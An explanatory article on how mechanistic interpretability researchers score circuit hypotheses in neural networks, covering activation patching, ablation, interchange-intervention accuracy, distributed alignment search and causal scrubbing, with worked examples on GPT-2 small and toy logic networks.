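# Partial Faithfulness Scores and the Comparison of Rival Circuit Hypotheses

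## What is a circuit hypothesis, and what does it mean to score one?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by the computations inside it. Engineers design the training process, but they do not write the procedure the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Training encodes that procedure in millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read it directly from them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of recovering it into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing that hypothesis, which includes scoring it.

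A circuit hypothesis is a claim about which parts of a network produce a certain behaviour, what those parts compute, or both. Researchers test it by changing something inside the network while it runs and comparing the output with what the hypothesis predicts. The score is usually a percentage, and it is usually below 100.

### The network as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. At each token position, the network keeps a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this vector and add to it. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the vector at a single position.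 The numbers a component outputs on a given input are its activation. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have often studied since, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

A network can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each component and a line wherever one component's output can feed into another. The lines far outnumber the nodes, because all components add to the same running vector and a head in an early layer can therefore influence anything in the layers above it. A circuit is a subset of the graph's components or connections that is claimed to carry out a behaviour. Researchers choose how large the components are. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows for circuits made of whole layers, of heads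 and MLP blocks, or of single neurons. Sharkey and colleagues warn that none of these is a natural unit. Individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so a component that belongs to a circuit may also contribute to other behaviours.

One of the most studied behaviours is indirect object identification. In the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is repeated as the giver, so GPT-2 small should predict the other name, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built the task from 15 sentence templates with randomly chosen names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

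Other set-ups give lower success rates. Mueller and colleagues let the network answer with any token in its vocabulary and got 92%; the run in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reached 79.7%. Researchers therefore have to define the behaviour before they can say how much of it a circuit explains.

### Swapping and removing activations

The basic experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites an activation during one run with a value saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that starts with two prompts that differ in only one respect. One such pair is the sentence about Mary and John and a version that ends "Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John".

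1. Run the network on the twin and save its activations.
2. Run the network on the original sentence, but overwrite the activation of one attention head with the saved one.
3. Compare the logits for "Mary" and "John" with those of an undisturbed run on the original.
4. Do the same for every other head of interest.

If the output shifts towards "John", the head carries some of the information that differs between the two sentences. *PatchLens* (2026), an explanation of the method for non-experts, describes three passes through the network, one on each prompt without patching and one with the patch.

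In an interchange intervention, we run the model on one prompt, the base input, but replace an activation with the value it takes on another prompt, the source input. Terminology varies, and some researchers use "activation patching" for any overwriting of activations, including overwriting with zeros. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping "activation patching" for all interventions on a network's hidden vectors and "interchange intervention" for the swap between two inputs.

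A patch can only reveal components that are sensitive to the difference between the two prompts. Both sentences above are about a drink and a store, so the patch won't reveal the components that process drinks and stores. Changing the second prompt changes what the patch can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing "Mary" with "Alice" shows where the network represents the names themselves. They also point out that swapping the two names throughout, so that the sentence opens with "When John and Mary" and Mary does the giving, shows where the network represents which name is the answer. This swap doesn't show where the network represents the answer's position, because the answer is still the name that comes first.

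The direction of the swap also matters. Call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted, and suppose that components A and B are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted one. If component C switches on only when A and B are both on, copying the corrupted value of A into a clean run switches C off, which shows that A matters. Copying the clean value of A into a corrupted run has no effect, because B is still off. If C instead switches on when either A or B is on, the results reverse. Corrupting A alone has no effect, because B keeps C on, but restoring A alone switches C back on. The same component may therefore appear to have no effect in one experiment and a full effect in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that the either-or pattern occurs in real transformers, in heads that serve as backups for one another.

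Ablation is overwriting with the aim of removing what a component contributes. There are three common replacements:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, however, and later components may depend on the usual level of the activation. Wang and colleagues suspected this as the reason for the noisy results they got with it.
- **Mean ablation** sets the activation to its average over a set of inputs. What varies across those inputs disappears and what they have in common survives, so the choice of inputs matters a good deal. For the Mary-and-John task Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the task's own sentences would have left in place the information that some name occurs twice, which is a large part of what the network needs.
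- **Resample ablation** inserts the value that the activation takes on another input. The mechanics are those of an interchange intervention. Mueller and colleagues cite an argument in its favour, that components then only ever take values that they would really take on some input.

To run a circuit by itself, a researcher ablates everything outside it and looks at what the network still does.

### Which parts, and what they compute

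Wang and colleagues' explanation of the Mary-and-John behaviour contains two claims, which people often conflate. The first is that 26 particular attention heads produce most of the behaviour. The second is that these heads carry out a procedure: find the names, discard the name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. When the team ablated the other attention heads, 87% of the logit difference remained. That figure is evidence for the first claim only, because it would have been the same if the 26 heads had produced "Mary" by a different procedure. To support the second claim, the team needed separate experiments on where the heads attend and what they copy. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that ablation can establish whether a network uses a concept, but not how. Accordingly, Mueller and colleagues run two separate competitions in *MIB*, one for methods that find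 circuits and one for methods that find where a network stores a given variable.

A claim about what a circuit's parts compute has to be more exact than a sentence of English, so it is usually written as a high-level causal model. This is a small algorithm made up of named variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might have a variable for the carry, which is 1 when the last digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise.

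The algorithm makes a claim about a network only when paired with an alignment, which states where in the network each variable is represented. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, an alignment assigns each high-level variable X a set Π_X of the network's own variables (some neurons, for instance, or some directions in a hidden vector) and a function π_X that translates their values into a value of X. The sets for different high-level variables cannot overlap, and the remaining network variables go into a leftover set, which is treated as detail under the hypothesis.

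Once a researcher has an alignment, they can perform the same intervention on both the algorithm and the network. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the base input 17 + 25, which has a carried one, and the source input 30 + 47, which has none. Copying the source's carry into the algorithm while it works on 17 + 25 changes the answer from 42 to 32. If the network also answers 32 after a swap at the location aligned with the carry, the result supports the hypothesis. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of agreements over many pairs of inputs.

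The same algorithm may run in different parts of a network, and the same part may fit two accounts of what it computes, so a claim about parts does not determine a claim about computation, or vice versa.

### Two formulas with the same outputs

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, built a case of the latter kind on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task whose input is a string of symbols t0, t1, t2 and so on. Three facts about the string matter: whether t2 differs from t4 (call this o1), whether t0 differs from t5 (o2), and whether t1 equals t3 (o3). The network has to say whether

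y = (o1 AND o2) OR o3

is true. The team generated 20,000 examples, with each of the three facts true half the time, and the network came to answer 99.7% of test cases correctly.

By the distributive law of logic, the formula is equivalent to

y = (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3).

A network could work in either way. The intermediate results differ, as the table of all eight cases shows, and the output never does.

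| o1 | o2 | o3 | o1 AND o2 | o1 OR o3 | o2 OR o3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| F | F | T | F | T | T | T |
| F | T | F | F | F | T | F |
| F | T | T | F | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | F | T | F | F |
| T | F | T | F | T | T | T |
| T | T | F | T | T | T | T |
| T | T | T | T | T | T | T |

The network was trained only on inputs and correct answers, so its training data does not favour one formula over another. A tester also cannot determine which formula the network uses from its answers alone, however many inputs they try.

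An intervention can distinguish between rival hypotheses. Suppose one researcher thinks a place in the network holds "o1 AND o2", and another thinks it holds "o1 OR o3". Take a base input on which all three facts are false and a source input on which o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false. Both expressions are false on the base and true on the source. Then copy the activation at the disputed place from source to base. If the place holds "o1 AND o2", the output should become true, because that expression is one side of an OR. If it holds "o1 OR o3", the output should stay false, because that expression is one side of an AND, and the other side, "o2 OR o3", is still false from the base input.

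Such rivals are easy to find. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) lists candidate algorithms, each with a different intermediate variable, for another logic task in GPT-2 small. In one, the network evaluates the expression inside the brackets and then applies the operator outside them. In another, it applies the outer operator to each piece first.

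### Why the scores are graded

Geiger and colleagues define an exact relation between algorithm and network that either holds or does not, but they add a graded version because the all-or-nothing one is less useful in practice. In trained networks, components outside a proposed circuit often contribute a little, and components inside it also have other functions. An incomplete hypothesis can also be right on most inputs. In the logic task, the crude formula "y = o3" gives the right output in seven of the eight rows above, and fails only where o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false.

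For circuits the usual score is faithfulness, the share of the full network's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller and colleagues write it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network scores 0, and one that matches the intact network scores 1. The 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit comes from a simpler sum without the ∅ terms: the circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the network's 3.56, a shortfall of 13%. Hypotheses that include an algorithm have scores of their own, among them interchange-intervention accuracy and the loss recovered under causal scrubbing, a test that resamples every activation in ways that should not matter if the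 hypothesis is right.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret than scores near the top or near chance. Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis that one location in the logic network holds the final answer y, and found an interchange-intervention accuracy of about 0.78. They judged this clearly above chance but far too low to accept the hypothesis. The score alone doesn't show whether the hypothesis is nearly right on all inputs or exactly right on some and wrong on the rest.

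Faithfulness compares one circuit with the whole network, so a second circuit can score just as high. Wang and colleagues found a smaller set of heads that kept about as much of the behaviour as their full circuit. Scores for different circuits are not shares of a single total, so if two circuits each score 87%, the sum exceeding 100% does not by itself show that the hypotheses disagree.

Two circuit hypotheses can be related in three ways, and more than one can hold at once. They overlap when their circuits share some components or connections (overlap in parts), or when both predict the network correctly on some of the same inputs (overlap in inputs). Two sets of components are redundant when each can sustain the behaviour without the other. Two hypotheses conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention on the same network, as the two accounts of the disputed place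 in the logic network do.

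## How is interchange-intervention accuracy computed?

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree, takes six steps to compute.

### The procedure

1. Choose a variable X in the high-level causal model, and the place in the network aligned with it, here called the site.
2. Choose a set D of input pairs, each made up of a base input b and a source input s.
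3. Run the network on s and save the activation at the site.
4. Run the network on b, overwrite the activation at the site with the saved one, and note the answer.
5. Do the same with the algorithm: work out the value of X for s, then run the algorithm on b with X held at that value.
6. Give the pair a 1 if the two answers match and a 0 if they don't. The IIA is the average over D.

As a formula,

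IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ N(b, site ← s) = H(b, X ← s) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs (b, s) in D, N is the network's answer after the swap, H is the algorithm's answer after the swap, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

IIA compares the network's answer with the algorithm's prediction for the swap, which often differs from the correct answer to the base input. In the addition example above, the network had to answer 32 to 17 + 25 to be counted as correct. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap overwrites an activation with itself, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out. They also show that IIA is a special case of a more general measure, approximate transformation.

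IIA is computed separately for each variable. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether interpretability methods single out one explanation, a score of 1 on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. This holds only if D contains every possible swap, and the number of swaps grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues describe a task with four positions and three possible shapes in each, which gives 81 inputs. There are 6,561 ordered pairs for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations for swapping two variables from two different sources. With ordinary text as input, researchers can only test a sample.

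### All 64 swaps in a small example

The logic task from the previous section has only eight kinds of input, so we can go through every pair. Imagine an idealised network that computes P = o1 AND o2 at one site and then outputs P OR o3. We swap the activation at that site for all 8 × 8 = 64 ordered pairs. After each swap the network's answer is

P(source) OR o3(base).

The true hypothesis predicts exactly this, so it scores 64 out of 64. The rival hypothesis from the previous section, that the same site holds Q = o1 OR o3, predicts

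Q(source) AND (o2 OR o3)(base).

Six of the 64 pairs look like this, with the three letters giving o1, o2 and o3 in order:

| Base | Source | Answer before swap | Network after swap | Rival's prediction | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFF | TTF | F | T | F | no |
| FTF | TTF | F | T | T | yes |
| TTF | FFF | T | F | F | yes |
| TTF | TFF | T | F | T | no |
| FFT | FFF | T | T | F | no |
| FFT | TTF | T | T | T | yes |

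To count the rest, sort the pairs by their base input.

- **o3 is true in the base (32 pairs).** The network answers "true" whatever we copy in. The rival predicts "true" whenever Q is true in the source, which holds for six of the eight sources. That gives 4 × 6 = 24 matches.
- **o2 and o3 are both false in the base (16 pairs).** The rival always predicts "false". It is right unless P is true in the source, so it is right for six sources out of eight, and we get 2 × 6 = 12 matches.
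- **o2 is true and o3 is false in the base (16 pairs).** The rival is right when P and Q have the same value in the source, which happens for four sources out of eight. That gives 2 × 4 = 8 matches.

The total is 44 out of 64, or 69%. If a paper reported this number without a comparison, a reader might well conclude that the rival hypothesis was mostly right.

A "hypothesis" that makes no claim about the site and predicts that the swap changes nothing scores 52 out of 64, or 81%, well above the rival. It is right for the 32 pairs where o3 is true in the base and for the 20 where o3 is false in the base but P has the same value in both inputs. Even answering "true" every time gets 40 out of 64.

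| Hypothesis | All 64 pairs | 12 pairs where the swap changes the answer | 52 pairs where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site holds o1 AND o2 (true) | 64 | 12 | 52 |
| Site holds o1 OR o3 (rival) | 44 | 4 | 40 |
| The swap changes nothing | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Always "true" | 40 | 6 | 34 |

### What to compare the score with

In this example, most swaps don't change the answer, so most pairs can't be used to distinguish a good hypothesis from an empty one. The rival's accuracy is 69% over all pairs, but only 33% on the 12 pairs where the answer does change.

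However, testing on those 12 pairs alone would be a mistake, because it would hide errors where a hypothesis predicts a change that doesn't happen. A hypothesis that every swap flips the answer would score 12 out of 12 on them, but 12 out of 64 overall. The rival makes 20 errors in total. In eight it misses a change that happens, and in the other 12 it predicts a change that doesn't happen. One remedy is to add the pairs on which the hypothesis predicts a change, which a researcher can identify before running the network. The rival predicts a change on 16 pairs and is right about four of them.

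The number of possible answers matters as well. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model Meta released in 2024, answers arithmetic questions, including sums of two numbers up to 100. For the sums, the best IIA for the first number at one point in the network was 61.7%. That is lower than the false rival's 69% but much stronger evidence. Copying in a first number from a random source leaves the sum unchanged only about once in a hundred times, so a prediction of "no change" would score around 1%.

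The score also applies only to the kind of prompts used in the pairs. Feucht and colleagues drew their pairs from prompts that the model answers correctly. The model got 65% of the month questions right, so the IIA of 93.4% for the starting month describes the network's behaviour only on those questions, not on the other 35%.

### Finding the site with distributed alignment search

We knew where P was in the example because we made up the network. In a trained network, a researcher has to find the site, and early work did so by trying groups of neurons one after another. This quickly becomes impractical. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimated that an exhaustive search over groups of 32 neurons in a layer of 768 would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds.

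Besides, the variable may not sit in any group of neurons. The same paper has a tiny network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°

h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1, so it computes x1 AND x2. Suppose a researcher aligns x1 with the first neuron, takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copies h1 from the source run into the base run. In the algorithm, the same swap makes x1 and x2 both 1, so it predicts "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

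The two inputs are both there in the hidden layer, but the axes are tilted by 20°. If we turn the pair (h1, h2) back by 20°, the first coordinate is exactly x1 and the second is exactly x2, and every swap then works. (The misaligned version is wrong on only one of the 16 possible pairs, incidentally, so its IIA is 94%. Always answering "false" would get 81%.)

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed, learns this rotation. It picks out k perpendicular directions in the network's hidden vector and swaps only the part of the vector that lies along them. If the directions are the columns of a matrix R, and h_b and h_s are the hidden vectors for the base and the source, the new vector is

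h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b).

Rᵀh gives the coordinates of a vector h along the chosen directions. The formula replaces the base's coordinates with the source's and leaves the component orthogonal to those directions unchanged.

Training starts from an initial rotation R. At each step the program performs swaps on a batch of pairs, measures how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts R by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's weights stay frozen. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the token position and the number of directions k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that also learns k.

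In their main test, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to determine whether two pairs of objects match in kind, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. Their hypothesized algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the results. Half the answers in their balanced data were "true", so an uninformative alignment would score about 0.50. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. The best group of neurons from a brute-force search reached 0.60. A different algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed close to 0.50 in every layer.

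### Why a learned alignment needs fresh pairs

DAS trains R to match the predictions of the hypothesis under test, so it favours directions that make that hypothesis score well, whether or not the network uses them in the way the hypothesis says. If R has enough adjustable numbers and there are few enough training pairs, it could fit chance features of those pairs. The usual remedy in machine learning is to train on some of the pairs and report the score on the rest.

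The tables in the 2023 paper give the IIA on training pairs, from the best of three runs. Using training pairs is probably harmless for the small equality network, since a rotation of 16 neurons has 120 free parameters and the team trained it on 640,000 pairs. They also applied DAS to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, where the hidden vector has 768 numbers. A perfect training score means less there, because a rotation of that vector has about 295,000 free parameters and they had at most 24,000 training pairs.

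Feucht and colleagues made 4,096 pairs for each task, trained on 3,584 and tested on the 512 held-out pairs. Their test scores at the layer of interest ranged from 61.7% to 98.7%. They tried several values of k and kept the one with the best test score, so even these scores may be slightly inflated.

A subspace can generalise to fresh pairs and still give a wrong picture of how the network normally works. One check is to run DAS on a network that has learned nothing. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this with randomly initialised networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer offers so many directions to search. A high score from a very wide layer should therefore come with the score of an untrained network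 of the same size.

The BERT experiment shows another limit of IIA. The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". The researchers then searched within that subspace and found a smaller one that represented the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that the original subspace stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, the same kind of second search did no better than chance.

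### A perfect score that explains nothing

Some hypotheses score 100% because they specify so little. For example, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the final answer predicts that the network will give the source's answer after a swap. If the site is large enough to carry everything the network needs from its input, the network must do so, because copying the site across amounts to replacing the base with the source.

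Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger included such a hypothesis in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and used DAS to test several accounts of what each layer holds. One account, that the layer holds X + Y with Z still to be added, was only partly accurate in the middle layers. Another, that the layer holds X + Y + Z, was perfectly accurate in all 12 layers, including the first few, where the three numbers could still be swapped separately and had not yet been added. They call this second account the trivial model, and it fits a network that adds from left to right, one that adds from right to left, and one that has memorised a table.

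It is trivial because of the size of the site. The claim that one particular small site holds the final answer can easily be false. In the 64-pair example, P's site does not hold the final answer, and the hypothesis that it does would score 40 out of 64. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger therefore report the IIA together with what they call strength, which is the share of inputs for which the hypothesis includes a claim about the intermediate steps.

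### From perfect subsets to an average

Geiger and his co-authors at first looked for the largest set of inputs within which every swap came out as predicted, rather than computing an average. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, ran interchange interventions on a BERT model and reported that it mirrored their algorithm on subsets of the data. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) continued this work on a harder dataset, whose sentences contain several quantifiers such as "every" and "some".

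This makes the result easy to state: the algorithm is right on these inputs. But a single failed swap between two inputs means that they cannot both be in the set, and Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger call the test too rigid for this reason. The test also needs a baseline as much as the average does. In the 64-pair example, the largest such set for the false rival has four of the eight inputs. One set of that size consists of the inputs with o3 true, where the answer is "true" before and after every swap. For the prediction that swaps change nothing, the largest set has six inputs.

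Geiger and colleagues credit the average to a 2022 paper, which appears to be *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, first posted in December 2021. A hypothesis can have a high average despite a few failures, and averages are easy to compare across layers and hypotheses. But an average doesn't show which inputs the failures came from, so two hypotheses with an IIA of 80% may fail on the same pairs or on entirely different ones.

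## How is loss recovered under causal scrubbing computed?

Unlike IIA, causal scrubbing usually gives a whole hypothesis a single score. It makes all the replacements the hypothesis allows in the same run and measures how much of the network's performance is left. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) developed the method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in *Causal Scrubbing*.

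Performance here usually means loss, the number that training reduces. A network has a low loss if it gives high probabilities to the right answers, and a confident wrong answer raises the loss a lot.

### Writing the hypothesis down

A hypothesis has three parts:

- **G** is the network drawn as a graph. It includes the calculation of the loss, so its final output is the loss on one input.
- **I** is the interpretation graph, which is the high-level causal model under another name.
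- **c** is the alignment. It matches each node of I with a node of G, and every arrow in I must have a matching arrow in G.

According to the hypothesis, any part of G that c leaves out is unimportant. The alignment implies only that if two inputs give the same value at a node of I, their activations at the matching node of G should be interchangeable. It does not translate activations into values of the high-level variables.

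Researchers may also rewrite G in any form that gives the same output on every input. For example, they can split an attention head's output into the part along certain directions and the remainder, and claim that only the first part matters.

### Unrolling the network and resampling

One component of a network often feeds several later ones. Suppose A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output D. There are three paths from A to D: A–B–D, A–C–D and A–B–C–D. Causal scrubbing unrolls the graph into a tree in which each path has its own copy of the input and of every component on it. The tree computes the same output as the network if every path gets the same input, but if the inputs differ, B can send D its activation on one input and send C its activation on another.

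The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset. Its label will be used only to calculate the loss.
2. Look at the nodes that feed the output. For each one that the hypothesis includes, draw a new input at random from those that give the matching node of I the same value as the reference does.
3. For the nodes that the hypothesis leaves out, draw one random input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
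4. Move to each node from step 2, treat the input drawn for it as the new reference, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every path reaches an input.
5. Run the tree forwards on this mixture of inputs and calculate the loss against the label from step 1.
6. Repeat many times. The average is the scrubbed loss.

The idealised logic network from the previous section computes o1 AND o2 at one site and combines the result with o3 by an OR. For the reference input TTF, the correct output is "true". Under the correct hypothesis, causal scrubbing must take the site's activation from an input where o1 AND o2 is true, such as TTT, and the other path's activation from an input where o3 is false, such as FFF. The network still outputs "true" after these replacements.

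Under the rival hypothesis, the site holds o1 OR o3 and the other path holds o2 OR o3. Both are true for TTF, so the site's activation may come from FFT and the other path's from FTF. But o1 AND o2 is false for FFT and o3 is false for FTF, so the network outputs "false".

An appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* proves that this procedure scrambles the inputs as thoroughly as the hypothesis allows. The mixture of inputs has the highest entropy possible while each node of I still receives its usual combinations of values.

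### The formula and its baseline

The scrubbed loss is hard to read without a scale, so Chan and colleagues convert it to a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network).

L_network is the loss of the intact network. L_random is its loss after the researchers shuffle the labels, so that each output is compared with another input's label. A hypothesis that nothing in the network matters scores 0%, and one that permits only harmless swaps scores 100%.

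For the logic network, we can use the share of wrong answers as the loss. The intact network makes no errors. It answers "true" on five of the eight inputs, so with shuffled labels it is wrong 2 × 5/8 × 3/8 = 46.9% of the time.

Five of the eight references have the right answer "true". For each of these, under the rival hypothesis, the site's value comes from one of six inputs, and o1 AND o2 is false in four of them. The other path's input also comes from a set of six, and o3 is false in two of those. The network therefore wrongly outputs "false" with probability 4/6 × 2/6 = 2/9. For the other three references, FFF, FTF and TFF, the chances of an error are 0, 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. The average error rate over all eight references is 26.4%, so the loss recovered is (46.9 − 26.4) / 46.9 = 44%.

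| Hypothesis | Wrong answers after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Site holds o1 AND o2, other path holds o3 (true) | 0% | 100% |
| Site doesn't matter, other path holds o3 | 18.8% | 60% |
| Site holds o1 OR o3, other path holds o2 OR o3 (rival) | 26.4% | 44% |
| Nothing matters | 46.9% | 0% |

As with IIA, the rival does worse than a hypothesis that makes no claim about the site at all.

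The percentage can be negative, or exceed 100% if scrubbing happens to improve the network. The appendix therefore warns that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction and mainly helps in comparing losses.

### A network that checks parentheses

Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer with three layers of two attention heads each. The model classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy and a loss of 0.0003 on the test sequences. The team had already studied the model by hand and thought it ran two tests. One checks that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The other reads from right to left and checks that every opening parenthesis has a closing one after it.

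Under the first hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the first head in layers 1 and 2, counting from zero) carry the result of the counting test, and head 2.1 carries the result of the other test. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. Adding a check to the counting test that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis raised the score to 93%. The missing check could not be identified from the 88% score alone, because the two versions of the test agree on most sequences, so a swap permitted by the wrong version is usually harmless.

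Next they added claims about how the heads obtain their results.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads carry the results of the two tests | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get theirs | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus how head 2.1 gets its result | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

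More specific claims permit more swaps, and each swap is another chance to expose a mistake. The claim about head 2.1 was especially vulnerable because that head checks for a failure at any position, and scrubbing draws a separate input for each of up to 40 positions. A single misleading activation can make the network output "unbalanced".

A model that ignores its input can recover more than 72% of the loss. In the test data, 26% of the sequences are balanced, and a model that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of 0.573, less than half of 1.22. On the same scale, this constant guess recovers 87%.

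One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment on the results and said they should probably have included the comparison in the original post. He still thought the explanation was meaningful, because the scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. He expected that simply rescaling its outputs would make it easily beat the constant guess. The accuracies support this somewhat, since the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. Another commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without a very extensive justification.

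The disagreement is partly about which loss should count as 0% recovered. Chan and colleagues chose the loss with shuffled labels because they wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses, including the confident ones. That loss was 4.30, far above the loss from a constant guess that is uninformed but cautious. If the constant guess were the zero point instead, the 93% score would become about 48% and the 72% score about −113%.

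### Induction in a small language model

The second case study concerns induction, in which a network completes a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Chan and colleagues studied it in a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks.

An attention head uses three sets of numbers, called queries, keys and values. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each earlier position, and the better they match, the more of that position's value it copies. In the simple account of induction, the query comes from the current token, "A". The key at the position of "B" comes from a first-layer head that has copied information about the token before "B", which is also "A". The query and key match, so the head copies the value, "B".

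This account recovered only 35% of the loss on web text where induction is likely to help. The team then allowed information to reach the head through additional paths, and the revised hypothesis recovered 86%. The simple account described a real mechanism but missed much of the information that determines where the head attends.

The absolute meaning of 86% is less clear. A few months after *Causal Scrubbing* was published, a co-author wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation "basically correct" at 95%. For the lower scores the team had obtained, he couldn't say whether the explanations were mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs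 that fool the network.

### Errors that cancel

Loss recovered compares two averages, so a false hypothesis can score 100% if scrubbing helps on some inputs as much as it hurts on others. For example, suppose a network should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is +1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores this number.

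Scrubbing may then replace the last number freely and must leave the others alone:

| Last number | Replaced by | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error is 2 both before and after scrubbing, so the hypothesis recovers 100% even though the network does use the last number. Scrubbing repairs some of the intact network's errors, which offsets the damage it does elsewhere. This cannot happen on a task where the network is perfect.

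Researchers at Redwood started looking at the loss on individual examples, which exposes the problem. Another remedy is to compare the scrubbed network's output with the intact network's output on the same input, instead of comparing both with the label. If the outputs are probabilities, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is a suitable measure. It is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a difference on one input can't cancel a difference on another.

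In a discussion under the appendix, a reader proposed comparing outputs in this way, and the reply was that this would reduce false positives but not eliminate them. Suppose three components contribute sin(x), sin(x) and −sin(x). A hypothesis that includes only the first may reproduce the output exactly while missing the other two, which cancel out. Matching the outputs also requires researchers to explain random quirks of the network that are unrelated to its success.

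### Hypotheses that permit the same swaps

Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation graph only to decide which inputs count as equivalent. Two hypotheses that group the inputs the same way at every node allow the same swaps and get the same score.

For instance, a hypothesis may use a single node to claim that a large part of the network sorts a list. The test can confirm that this part's output depends on the list in the right way, but it can't show which sorting algorithm the network uses. Likewise, if one node covers our whole logic network, its two equivalent formulas both score 100%. Their scores differ only when the researcher assigns the intermediate steps to places in the network, as in the calculation above.

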